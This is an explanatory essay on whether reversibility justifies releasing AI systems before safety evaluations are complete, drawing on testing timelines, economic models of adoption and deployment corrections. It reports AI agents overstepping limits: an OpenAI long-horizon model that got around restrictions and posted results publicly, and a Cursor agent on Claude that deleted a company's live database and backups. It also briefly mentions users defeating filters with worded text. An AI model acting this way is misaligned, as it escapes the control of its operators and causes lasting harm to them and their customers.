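# Does the ability to correct errors later justify releasing AI systems before their evaluations are complete?

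## What is decided when an AI system is released before its evaluations are finished?

Pre-deployment evaluation tests an artificial intelligence (AI) system's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before a given group of people may use it. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on these tests (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), but they do not always wait for the tests to end. A company may open a chatbot to the public while outside testers are still examining it, or a government office may let claimants use one before anyone has checked its answers against the local rules. A common defence of such decisions is that the people responsible can correct mistakes later by restricting access, returning to an earlier version or withdrawing the system. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a related principle, iterative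 deployment, under which the company releases successive systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer.

A model is a trained program whose learned behaviour is stored in numbers called weights. A system is the model plus everything around it, such as a chat window, content filters, web access and other tools. GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. A test result for the model alone may not hold once someone connects the model to new tools.

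### What the tests measure

Ability tests measure what a model can do, including harmful things. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes tests for dangerous abilities as typically run before safeguards are added. Testers may use every available tool, because they want to find the most the model could do if misused. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people carry out a task. One group uses the model and another uses only web search, and both attempt, for example, steps of a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of the added risk.

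Safeguard tests come later and measure how much of that danger remains once the developer has added refusals and filters. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to provoke misuse, serves both purposes. Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, such as whether it deceives its user or ignores a limit it was given. These tendencies are hard to establish with a single question. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which the developer Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss how a model responds as a conversation develops.

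Most of this testing happens inside the company. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), outsiders have usually tested a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) remotely, without access to the developer's live internal systems.

The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, has a planned sequence of evaluations before release. Its staff test every release candidate by hand in five languages. For scenarios with malicious users, they also test copies with the trained refusals removed, to check that the model lacks the dangerous ability and isn't just refusing to use it. Three outside bodies get early access: a security firm tests for cyberattack skills, a defence ministry campus assesses overall risk, and a federal laboratory looks at chemical, biological and similar weapons. The project's safety lead then recommends for or against release.

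### How an evaluation can be partial

An evaluation is partial if people get access while some of the tests that the developer, a regulator or an outside tester planned are unfinished. In the clearest cases, a test was never run. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 with a published safety report that covered only a related model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, drew attention to this but could not rule out unpublished internal tests. Mahajan and the co-author later accepted that Pro was probably the same model with extra software that compares several lines of reasoning. OpenAI had defended a similar omission for GPT-5's Pro version by calling the base model's results "strong proxies". Yet it did run biology tests on that version because the base model was already near a danger threshold, in effect conceding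 that the proxy is least reliable near such a threshold, where accurate results matter most.

A developer may also test an earlier version of the system than the one it releases. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports all its results from a "near-final release checkpoint". How much this matters depends on what changed afterwards. A former technical employee calls the practice bad, while OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relays a Financial Times report. Readers outside the company cannot check this. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, developers should therefore state which version they tested and, if none matches the released one, estimate the difference in ability.

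Testers may also run out of time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from developers' and testers' documents with an AI model's help, is the best public list of testing periods. It covers only disclosed durations, so it cannot be taken to represent the whole industry. On that list, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. Apollo Research, another outside tester, received its first checkpoint of the same model twelve days before launch and gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take too long to develop. A short testing period does not always mean less thorough testing, though, and OpenAI attributes some of its speed to automation.

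Finally, testing or analysis can continue after the launch. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but its external red-teamers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June. Anything they found after the launch date came too late to affect the decision. Late publication is different, because an unpublished test may still have informed the decision, even if nobody outside the company can verify it. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, for example, its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model beforehand and that a safety report was "forthcoming".

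Defining "partial" by reference to a plan is awkward. A developer that plans three tests and completes them has finished its evaluation, while one that completes twenty-five of thirty planned tests has not, even though the second may know far more about its system. Vague plans also make it harder to tell whether an evaluation is finished. In its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises independent testing of certain abilities "when available and feasible", so it is hard to say when such a test is missing. A finished evaluation also becomes incomplete when the system changes. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to repeat safeguard tests after further training, after a change of safeguards and whenever the model gets a new tool.

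### Who gets access

Deployment means putting a system to real use, and "before deployment" refers to a different time for each group of users. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. This usually happens before public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 internally while it was still training the model. A test that ends just before a public launch may therefore come months after employees started using the system.

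Internal use carries risks because employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, including access to the company's own code. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. California's statute on advanced AI explicitly covers internal use, but Kwon and Casper read a bill before the US Congress as allowing enforcement only once a company releases a system externally.

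Limited deployment gives access to selected users, such as a few customers or vetted researchers, while general deployment gives it to the public. In both, the developer can keep the model on computers it controls and let users reach it through a website or a programming interface, so it can also cut off their access.

Publishing open weights removes that control. Anyone can download the model's parameters, copy them and modify them, and the developer cannot withdraw those copies later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "irreversibly once weights are released", with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. It calls for tests of worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) limits its proposals for restricting a model after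 release to models whose developer still controls access.

### What "reversible" can refer to

Where the developer keeps control, the claim that a release is reversible may refer to access to the system, the system's behaviour, or its effects on people and the world. A release can be reversible in one of these respects but not in the others.

Suppose a city benefits office puts its first chatbot on its website on a Monday. Staff have tested its answers about eligibility but have not finished testing its answers about appeals. The chatbot tells people whose claims the office has refused that they have 60 days to appeal, when the limit is actually 30. A caseworker notices the error the following Monday, and the office takes the chatbot offline within an hour.

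Withdrawal, the ending or suspension of access, is now complete, and nobody will get the wrong date from the chatbot again. Correcting its behaviour takes longer. Engineers cannot use a rollback, which replaces a released version with an earlier one, because no earlier version exists. They instead correct the rule, finish the appeals tests and restore the service on Thursday.

The effects of the error are harder to correct. Of the 500 people who asked about appeals that week, most still have time to appeal, and an email can give them the right date. Forty have missed the deadline. The office may be able to accept their appeals late, if the law allows it, but officials and lawyers would have to decide that, and changing the software would not help. A few of the forty have already given up their flats. Some other people heard the wrong date from a neighbour and never used the chatbot, so the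 office has no record of whom to contact.

The detection lag is the time from when an error starts doing harm to when someone able to act recognises it, here the week before the caseworker noticed. Correction time runs from that recognition to the end of the harmful effect. It is an hour if one counts only the chatbot's answers, but months if one includes the reopened appeals. Residual harm is what remains after the correction, here the lost flats. An error is fully reversible only if someone can undo its effects without an unacceptable burden, and being able to switch the system off does not show that this is possible.

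*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI, with milder consequences, during limited internal use of a model built to work unattended for long periods. The model got around restrictions and posted its results on a public site. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other people had already read it and used the method in their own work. The company could pause access to the model immediately, but changing the model's behavior required new tests, more training and closer monitoring, and OpenAI could not make readers forget the method.

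### The argument in premises

The case for releasing a system before its evaluations are complete, on the ground that errors can be corrected, comes to this:

1. If the system has a serious error, someone able to act will notice it.
2. Someone can correct the error, and will.
3. Little harm remains after the correction.
4. Waiting for the remaining tests has a real cost.
5. The remaining tests would not have prevented enough harm to repay that cost.

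Therefore the developer or government should release now.

Strictly, the last two premises are enough by themselves. If the missing tests are not worth the wait, early release is right whether or not anything is reversible. The first three premises make premise 5 believable, because errors that people catch and repair quickly do limited damage, so tests that would have caught them sooner prevent little harm. Premise 5 could also rest on the claim that the tests are poor and would have missed the error anyway. Advocates of early release tend to conflate this claim with the argument from correction, but it has nothing to do with correction and gives no reassurance about what happens to people after a faulty system is released.

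Premise 3 also omits temporary harm. A claimant who goes without money for a fortnight and then receives it in full may have no lasting loss, but was still harmed during that fortnight. That harm belongs in the comparison under premise 5.

Each premise needs its own evidence for each kind of error. The same chatbot might satisfy all five premises for clumsy wording but fail the third for wrong appeal deadlines. A general-purpose model could easily satisfy them for wrong answers about history but fail for help with a pathogen.

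Careless framing exaggerates premise 4 more than any other premise, because it assumes that without general release nobody gets the system, when the real alternative is often a narrower release. OpenAI mentions constrained environments and trusted users as options for riskier models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes the same point about open weights, where a developer can widen access gradually before it publishes anything. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That decision concerned general release and did not by itself settle whether anyone should use the model. Premise 4 should therefore count only the value that general access would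 add to a limited release. The benefits office, for example, could have given its chatbot to twenty caseworkers for that first week. They know the appeal deadline, and claimants would have kept telephoning as they had the week before.

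## When does the ability to reverse a release favour releasing early?

Economists studied a general version of this question in two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. Both showed that someone who expects to learn more later should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step now, even one that looks worthwhile on average.

Suppose a council can drain a wetland to grow crops worth €10 million, €1 million of it in the first year. There is an even chance that the wetland protects a town downstream, in which case draining it would cause €16 million of flood damage from the second year onwards. A survey will show within a year whether it does. Draining now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the crops are worth €10 million and the expected damage is €8 million, which leaves €2 million. If the council instead waits for the survey and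 drains only if the town is safe, it loses the first year's crops but has an even chance of gaining the remaining €9 million, which is worth €4.5 million on average. The extra €2.5 million it can expect from keeping its choice open is the option value of waiting.

Now suppose the council could refill the wetland at no cost. It could drain at once, collect the first year's crops and refill if the survey results were bad. That plan is worth €5.5 million, more than waiting, because draining early no longer rules out having the wetland later.

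Later economists applied the same reasoning to business investment, calling it real options. As Tewari (2026) summarises their result in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a firm facing an irreversible investment should generally require more than a positive expected return before it commits. Reversibility weakens the case for waiting in all of these problems. In the wetland example, though, the survey arrives whether or not the council drains anything. What an AI developer learns may depend on whether it releases the system.

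### When harm comes to light only through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people discover an AI system's harms by using it. This seems true of some harms. A chatbot may weaken students' motivation by making their work harder to assess, or it may tutor them well, and laboratory tests are poorly suited to showing which effect is larger over several years. Gans considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, not human extinction. Overall, he concludes in both this paper and the version published in *Economic Policy* (Gans, 2025) that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if adoption is reversible.

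The model has two periods and a planner who cares about everyone's welfare. In each period the planner chooses a level of adoption, x, between 0 (nobody uses the technology) and 1 (everybody does). Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability µ the technology is harmful, and then full adoption also does damage d per period. Benefit and damage are both proportional to x. Damage exceeds benefit, so a planner who knew the technology was harmful would set x to 0. The planner multiplies second-period gains and losses by a discount factor δ, which is slightly less than 1.

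If the technology is harmful, a warning appears at the end of the first period with probability x, the share of users who have adopted it. Adoption by a tenth of users therefore reveals the harm one time in ten, and full adoption reveals it for certain. There are no false alarms. If no warning appears, the planner lowers their estimate of the probability of harm from µ to µ(1 − x)/(1 − µx).

Suppose b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9, which are illustrative values, not estimates for any real system. A planner who could never learn anything would adopt if the benefit exceeded the expected damage (b > µd), which here means if µ was below 0.20.

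Suppose now that adoption is reversible. If the planner adopts fully, the first period is worth b − µd on average. In the second period the planner withdraws a harmful technology and gets nothing, or keeps a safe one and gets b again. The total is

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b,

which is positive as long as

µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9/5.9 ≈ 0.32.

So at µ = 0.25 the planner should adopt, even though the first period alone has an expected loss of 0.25. The second period is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which more than offsets that loss. This is the basic argument for early release. The planner can accept a likely loss to learn the result because it will withdraw if the result is bad.

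The 2024 manuscript gives the denominator of this limit as d − δb, which would raise the limit to 0.46. This appears to be a mistake, because the manuscript's expression for the total leads to d + δb. At µ = 0.40, for instance, full adoption is worth 1 − 2 + 0.54, a loss of 0.46.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner can expand in the second period but can't cut back. After a warning, the existing users go on suffering damage and the planner merely stops adding more. If no warning comes, everybody adopts. The expected total becomes

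(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The last term is the value of learning. It contains x, the chance of a warning, multiplied by 1 − x, the share of people who have not yet adopted, because they are the only ones a warning can still help. Learning is therefore worth nothing if nobody adopts and nothing if everybody does. Setting the slope of the total to zero gives the best level of first-period adoption:

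x = 1/2 + (b − µd) / (2δµ(d − b)).

This formula gives full adoption when µ falls to b/((1 + δ)d − δb), or about 0.12 in the example. At µ = 0.15 the best level of adoption is about 73%, even though a planner with no prospect of learning would adopt fully. At µ = 0.20 the best level is 50%. Between µ = 0.20 and about 0.23, the planner should still adopt in part, but only to learn. Above that, the whole plan has a negative value and the planner should not adopt at all.

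The manuscript's formulas need correcting here too. Its expression for partial adoption has an extra term and gives more than 100% at µ = 0.15, which contradicts the manuscript's own limit for full adoption. The manuscript also has pessimistic planners adopting in part up to µ = 0.27. Above that value, a quiet first period would no longer justify expansion, but the plan as a whole may not be worth starting even below it. At µ = 0.25, the best partial adoption loses about 0.11. These corrections don't affect Gans's main conclusion, but they make the case for early adoption narrower than the printed formulas suggest.

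### When tests can find the harm

Gans contrasts learning by use with "lab learning", where evidence of harm can emerge without any adoption. Pre-deployment evaluation is lab learning. If adoption is reversible, the prospect of lab results doesn't change what the planner should do in the first period, because the results will come anyway and the planner can act on them in the second. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner has a reason to hold back until the results arrive, as the council did with its wetland.

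The table gives the limits from the example and Gans's comparison with a planner who can't learn at all. The laboratory column assumes that tests detect every harm.

| | Learning by use | Learning in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Faster adoption: full up to µ = 0.32 instead of 0.20 | No change: full up to µ = 0.20 |
| **Irreversible** | Slower if µ is below 0.20, faster just above it: full up to 0.12, then a falling share up to 0.23 | Slower if µ is below 0.20, no change above it: full up to 0.12, then none until the results are in |

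Only the top left cell, where the release is reversible and the harm is found through use, fully supports early release. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of the article, similarly argues that the reason to pause is to learn during the pause, and that if nobody can learn anything in that time, only someone who is very worried has reason to wait.

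A developer with unfinished tests fits neither column, because it can learn in both ways. It can release now and learn from users, or wait one period and learn from the remaining tests. Gans compares each kind of learning with no learning, but his reversible model is easily extended to compare them with each other. Let t be the probability that the remaining tests would reveal a harm if there is one. At µ = 0.25, releasing now is worth 0.425, as before. Waiting, and then releasing only if the tests find no harm, is worth 0.9 × (t − 0.25), or zero if t is below 0.25. The two options are worth the same when t is about 0.72. If t is higher, the developer should wait, even though it could reverse the release completely.

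With perfect tests, the limit for early release falls back to 0.20. Reversibility then does not help justify releasing a system that looks harmful on average, since the tests provide the same information without the damage. Below 0.20, the developer should release at once however good the tests are, because the first period is beneficial on average and testing can continue during it. This second result supports early release more strongly, but it relies heavily on the assumption that withdrawing the system ends the harm.

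Which column describes AI better depends on the harm. Gans accepts that testing beforehand works for drugs, building materials and many physical products, where test results resemble what happens afterwards. He thinks it works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. That is plausible for schools and social media, but much less so for a chatbot that gives the wrong appeal deadline, because anyone with the rulebook could have found that error in an afternoon before release.

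### When learning comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a much more cautious conclusion. They assume that society learns about a technology's dangers over time, at a rate that does not depend on how many people use it. They assume this for simplicity, but also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

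In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the economy has many sectors, each of which uses an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability µ there will be a disaster, meaning the discovery that the new technology has seriously harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at an average rate of λ per year. From then on, every sector that still uses the new technology does damage in proportion to the technology's quality, on the reasoning that a more capable system is more dangerous in the wrong hands. A sector avoids the damage if it goes back to the old technology, but with probability η it can't. They give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

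Write Qₙ and Qₒ for the quality of the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ for their growth rates, ρ for the rate at which society discounts the future, α for how well the new technology suits the sector, and h for the damage per unit of quality. Before any disaster, the sector should switch to the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > µλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (h − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

The left side is the extra output the sector gains immediately, and the right side is the expected loss. A disaster strikes in the coming year with a probability of roughly µλ, and if it does, there is a probability η that the sector cannot return to the old technology. The bracketed term is the resulting loss, which consists of the old technology's output from then on plus all future damage in excess of what the new technology produces. As years pass without a disaster, µ falls and the new technology's output advantage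 over the old grows, so sectors switch to it one after another, starting with the least dangerous.

To see how long this might take, Acemoglu and Lensman set µ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. They set η at 0.5 and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average and does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster. The 2023 working paper has the same figures.

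The condition also determines when sectors start to switch, which matters more for a decision about early release. With these numbers, the first sector in the slower-growing case switches at about year 18, when the probability of a disaster has fallen from 20% to about 9%. The last switches at about year 43.

A better technology should spread more slowly when the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's output. One reason is that its potential damage grows with its abilities. The other is that, when future output grows nearly as fast as society discounts it, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses little of it. If the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

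The 40-year figure concerns a whole economy's move to a new technology, so it isn't advice about a particular chatbot. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the calculation's inputs. The calculation is useful here because it shows how strongly the answer depends on η. If η is zero, the right side of the condition disappears, whatever the values of µ and h, and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology produces more than the old. In the calibration, the two start out equal and the new one improves faster, so every sector should switch immediately, even though the probability of a disaster and the size of the damage are unchanged. With η at 0.05, full adoption takes about 15 years in the slower-growing case.

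Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less than their conclusions suggest. Their models make opposite assumptions about how people learn, but in both, the case for caution depends on being unable to reverse adoption. Both models take reversibility as given, either as η or as a choice between reversible and irreversible adoption, so neither shows how reversible a real AI release is.

### Who decides, and who bears the damage

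So far, the decision-maker has been a planner who counts everyone's losses. In practice companies decide, and some of the damage falls on other people. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also work out what firms would do if each sector's firm kept all the output but bore only part of the damage. The firm's condition for switching is the same as the planner's, except that the firm's smaller share of the damage replaces h. Because the firm expects to lose less, it switches sooner.

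In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the damage a firm bears is the square root of the damage to society. The most dangerous sector does damage worth five times its output, but its firm bears only about 2.2 times. With that figure in the condition, the last firm in the slower-growing case switches after about 31 years instead of 43. Firms can also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so a platform might be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last.

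They consider two remedies. A tax on using the technology could make each firm face the full expected damage, and the right tax is proportional to both η and the gap between social and private damage. Setting it separately for each sector takes a lot of information. A cruder alternative is to let the safer sectors adopt the technology freely and bar the most dangerous ones from using it until a fixed date, by which time society will know more.

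The tax is proportional to η, so it falls to zero when every sector can go back. But the formula also assumes that a firm's own share of the damage is large enough to make it go back after a disaster, so reversibility alone does not justify leaving firms to themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman point out in a footnote that without this assumption, some firms would keep using the harmful technology even where they could give it up. The disinformation platform is one such firm, because it could withdraw the tool at any time but has no reason to when other people bear most of the harm.

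The second premise of the case for early release is that someone can correct the error and will. An engineer can say whether the error can be corrected, but whether anyone will correct it depends on who loses money when the system goes offline. If the developer loses money and the harm falls on strangers, a result derived for a planner, such as Gans's limit of 0.32, does not apply unless someone else has the power to order withdrawal.

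### Late warnings and lasting harm

Both models also understate how hard correction is. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everyone learns of the disaster as soon as it happens, and a sector that can reverse its adoption does so immediately and suffers no damage. Gans's model is more realistic because the planner bears a full period of damage before the warning comes. But the warning always comes at the end of that period, and at full adoption it is certain to come.

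His model is simple enough that we can relax these assumptions one at a time. If full adoption revealed a harm only half the time, the limit for early adoption would fall from 0.32 to about 0.25, and if it never did, the limit would return to 0.20.

Harm that outlasts withdrawal has a similar effect. Suppose the warning is perfect and the planner withdraws the technology at once, but half the damage continues through the second period. Full adoption now breaks even at µ = 0.23. Acemoglu and Lensman's η misses this harm because it measures only whether someone can stop using a system. The benefits office could switch its chatbot off, so its η was zero and the damage in their model would be zero too, despite the lost flats. A low η therefore does not support the third premise of the case for early release.

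### Releasing to some people first

Neither model is much help in judging limited release. In Gans's reversible case, the best choice is always to release to everybody or nobody, because the model assumes that the chance of a warning rises in strict proportion to use. A trial with 1% of users does 1% of the damage but has only a 1% chance of revealing the harm, so small trials are no better than large ones at revealing harm relative to the damage they do. For a pessimistic planner they are worse, because a small trial that reveals no harm isn't reassuring enough to change the decision that follows. Gans's commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) nonetheless recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. That advice is sensible, but it requires a different assumption about how the chance of a warning depends on use.

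A small trial often reveals more than its size would suggest. For example, a week's trial among the benefits office's caseworkers would very probably have exposed the wrong deadline. If a tiny trial were certain to reveal the harm, then at µ = 0.25 in Gans's example it would be worth about 0.675, compared with 0.425 for full release and 0 for no release.

In Tewari's model, a firm can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait, while the technology available outside the firm keeps improving. Deploying earns money at once but requires a large sunk cost, and the installed system may benefit from only part of the later improvements. Waiting is free, but the firm learns nothing from it. A pilot costs a little and builds skills that make a later deployment more valuable. It is better than waiting if and only if the expected gain from those skills exceeds the pilot's cost.

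In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, a system that captures only 20% of later improvements is worth −0.098 if the firm deploys now, 0.117 if it runs a pilot and 0.014 if it waits. If the system could capture 80%, immediate deployment would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice. More uncertainty about future technology raises the value of waiting and of the pilot but not of deploying now, because a firm that waits or runs a pilot can still decline to go further. So a firm may have good reason to run a small pilot early and delay full deployment.

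Tewari, who works at an investment firm that specialises in AI, considers the costs a company bears itself but not harm to the public. This limits what his paper can show about releasing an untested system. In his model, the most a firm can lose on a pilot is the pilot's cost, but that limit doesn't apply to the harm other people might suffer. For example, a hospital might spend €50,000 on a trial that injures a patient. Pilots in the model also don't reveal faults. They give the firm a known amount of skill, whereas a developer releases a system to a few people before its tests are finished to learn something unknown about the system.

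Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model the problem more closely in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. In their model, a developer can release a system to part of the population, observe the results, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. The system can harm people who never chose to use it. They assume that the chance of learning something rises steeply with the first few users and then levels off. Under that assumption, if the system looks harmful on average, the best plan is always to test it on a limited group, and the more harmful it looks, the smaller the group should be. If it looks beneficial enough even after counting the harm to others, immediate general release is best.

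In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, developers release to more people than they should because they ignore most of the harm to others and are assumed to be more optimistic than the public. Making developers pay for the damage they cause would solve the first problem but not the second, since optimistic developers don't expect to have to pay. The preprint proposes that a regulator decide at the start whether a system needs a limited trial and, after the trial, whether it may be released to everyone. It cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of a limited rollout.

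This is the best of the four models for a decision about partial evaluation, because it includes both limited release and harm to outsiders. It supports early access for a small group much more readily than for the public. But it too assumes that a release is reversible, so that the harm stops once the developer withdraws the system.

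## What can be undone once an AI system is in use?

A developer that runs an AI system on its own computers can change almost anything about how people use it in the future, but very little about what it has already produced or done.

### What a developer can change

In 2023, when most work on AI safety concerned tests before release, O'Brien and colleagues compiled the options developers have after release. They call these options "deployment corrections" and sort them into five kinds, which a developer can combine.

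| Correction | Examples | What the developer needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban an account, or keep access only for approved customers | Verified identities and a list of approved customers |
| Restrict volume | Cap the requests per hour, the number of users or the number of applications | Records of use for each account |
| Restrict abilities | Filter outputs, stop customers retraining the model, or retrain it to refuse | Tested filters and a way to spot abnormal output |
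| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut off web access and other tools | Contract terms and knowledge of what customers do with the model |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, cut its power or destroy it | A fallback, notice to customers and someone with authority to decide |

Everything in the table requires control of access to the model. If a business partner holds its own copy of the weights, the developer has to get that partner to agree in advance to corrections. If the model runs on a cloud company's machines, that company can also shut off access, so O'Brien and colleagues want the developer and the cloud company to work from a shared plan.

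Without logs of who received which output, a developer can stop an error but can't warn the people it affected. Even good logs have gaps. For example, if a travel company builds an assistant on the developer's model, the developer may see only the company's account and not the individual travellers.

The fallback can be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and it can fail too. An earlier model may have the same fault, which is why the options include removing several versions at once. An application that sends the model 200-page contracts will break if the substitute can accept only 100 pages.

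Businesses that depend on the model need to know beforehand that they might lose it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that let the developer restrict or withdraw the model, with exceptions to any guarantee of continuous service. Without those exceptions, the guarantee puts pressure on the developer to restore a dangerous model too soon. When the developer withdraws a model, it should first contact customers whose services affect people's safety.

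A developer is more likely to correct a system if it has several ways to do so. A company that can only shut everything down will probably hesitate longer than one that can block a single feature. But milder corrections are easier to get around. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2* describes how users defeat filters and hidden instructions using only carefully worded text. Retraining has a similar weakness, since O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a common method steers a model away from dangerous output without removing the underlying ability. A developer may therefore fix the reported failure but leave the same ability available to anyone who words the request differently.

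### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can't impose any of the five corrections on open weights that other people have downloaded. It can take down its download page, which makes the model harder to find, but Bengio and colleagues point out that determined users can still get it from anyone who has stored or reposted it. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), this works only if those who build on the model choose to adopt it. People who want to exploit the fault have no reason to switch to the corrected version.

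*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts two OpenAI releases. The company corrected a faulty update of GPT-4o by returning users to the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from a single website. Other people have already retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer can also lose control of a model by accident. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA.

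Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them away from a hospital or researcher who relies on them. This benefits users, but it also means that a developer can't defend releasing the weights by saying it will withdraw them if they prove dangerous.

Keeping a model's weights private does not fully prevent copying. Another developer can put many questions to the model, save the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones, a technique called distillation. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining an open model from Alibaba on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took less than half an hour on 16 specialised chips, and the open model's score on a mathematics competition roughly doubled.

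The open model probably had much of the ability before it was retrained on Gemini's answers, so 1,000 answers would not be enough to copy everything Gemini can do. But the retrained model would have worked just as well if Google had shut Gemini down the next day. Limiting how many answers users can get can slow this kind of copying while the original is in use, but it doesn't affect answers already saved.

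### Information, and actions in other people's systems

Once someone has learned something from an AI system, the developer can only stop others from learning it the same way. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who obtains the design of a new pathogen and circulates it. Closing the user's account wouldn't retrieve the design, so they recommend filters that automatically block such output before anyone receives it. OpenAI had a much milder version of this problem when other people kept using a method that its long-running model had posted publicly. The damage from a disclosure also depends on whether the owner can replace what leaked, since a bank can issue a new card number within days but a patient can't get a new medical history.

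An AI agent, which carries out tasks by operating other software, can do lasting damage even if nobody reads or believes anything it writes. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), an operator can always roll an agent's working memory back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the agent's changes to the outside world.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring exactly what was there before an action. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A deleted file with no copy fails the first condition, a payment that the recipient would have to return fails the second, and an email that someone has read fails the third.

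Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the category that is hardest to recover from. The labels are drafts prepared with an AI system's help, and nobody independent has checked them. Because the figures count kinds of tool, they don't show how often agents' mistakes are irreversible. But they suggest that a developer who connects a model to many ordinary tools should expect some of its actions to be permanent.

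A case from April 2026 shows how much can depend on someone other than the AI developer. PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the agent ran into a login problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In about nine seconds, it deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it.

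Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, gave customers 48 hours to cancel deletions made through its website. But Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the programming interface the agent used ran deletions immediately, with no way to undo them. Railway also kept separate disaster backups, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive learning of the loss, after about 30 hours of disruption.

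PocketOS's customers had meanwhile been doing emergency work by hand. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, written before the recovery, describes the founder working with them to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The recovery did not give anyone that time back. Anthropic could not have restored any bookings by withdrawing Claude from all its customers. Railway could restore them because it had a separate copy, and it has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

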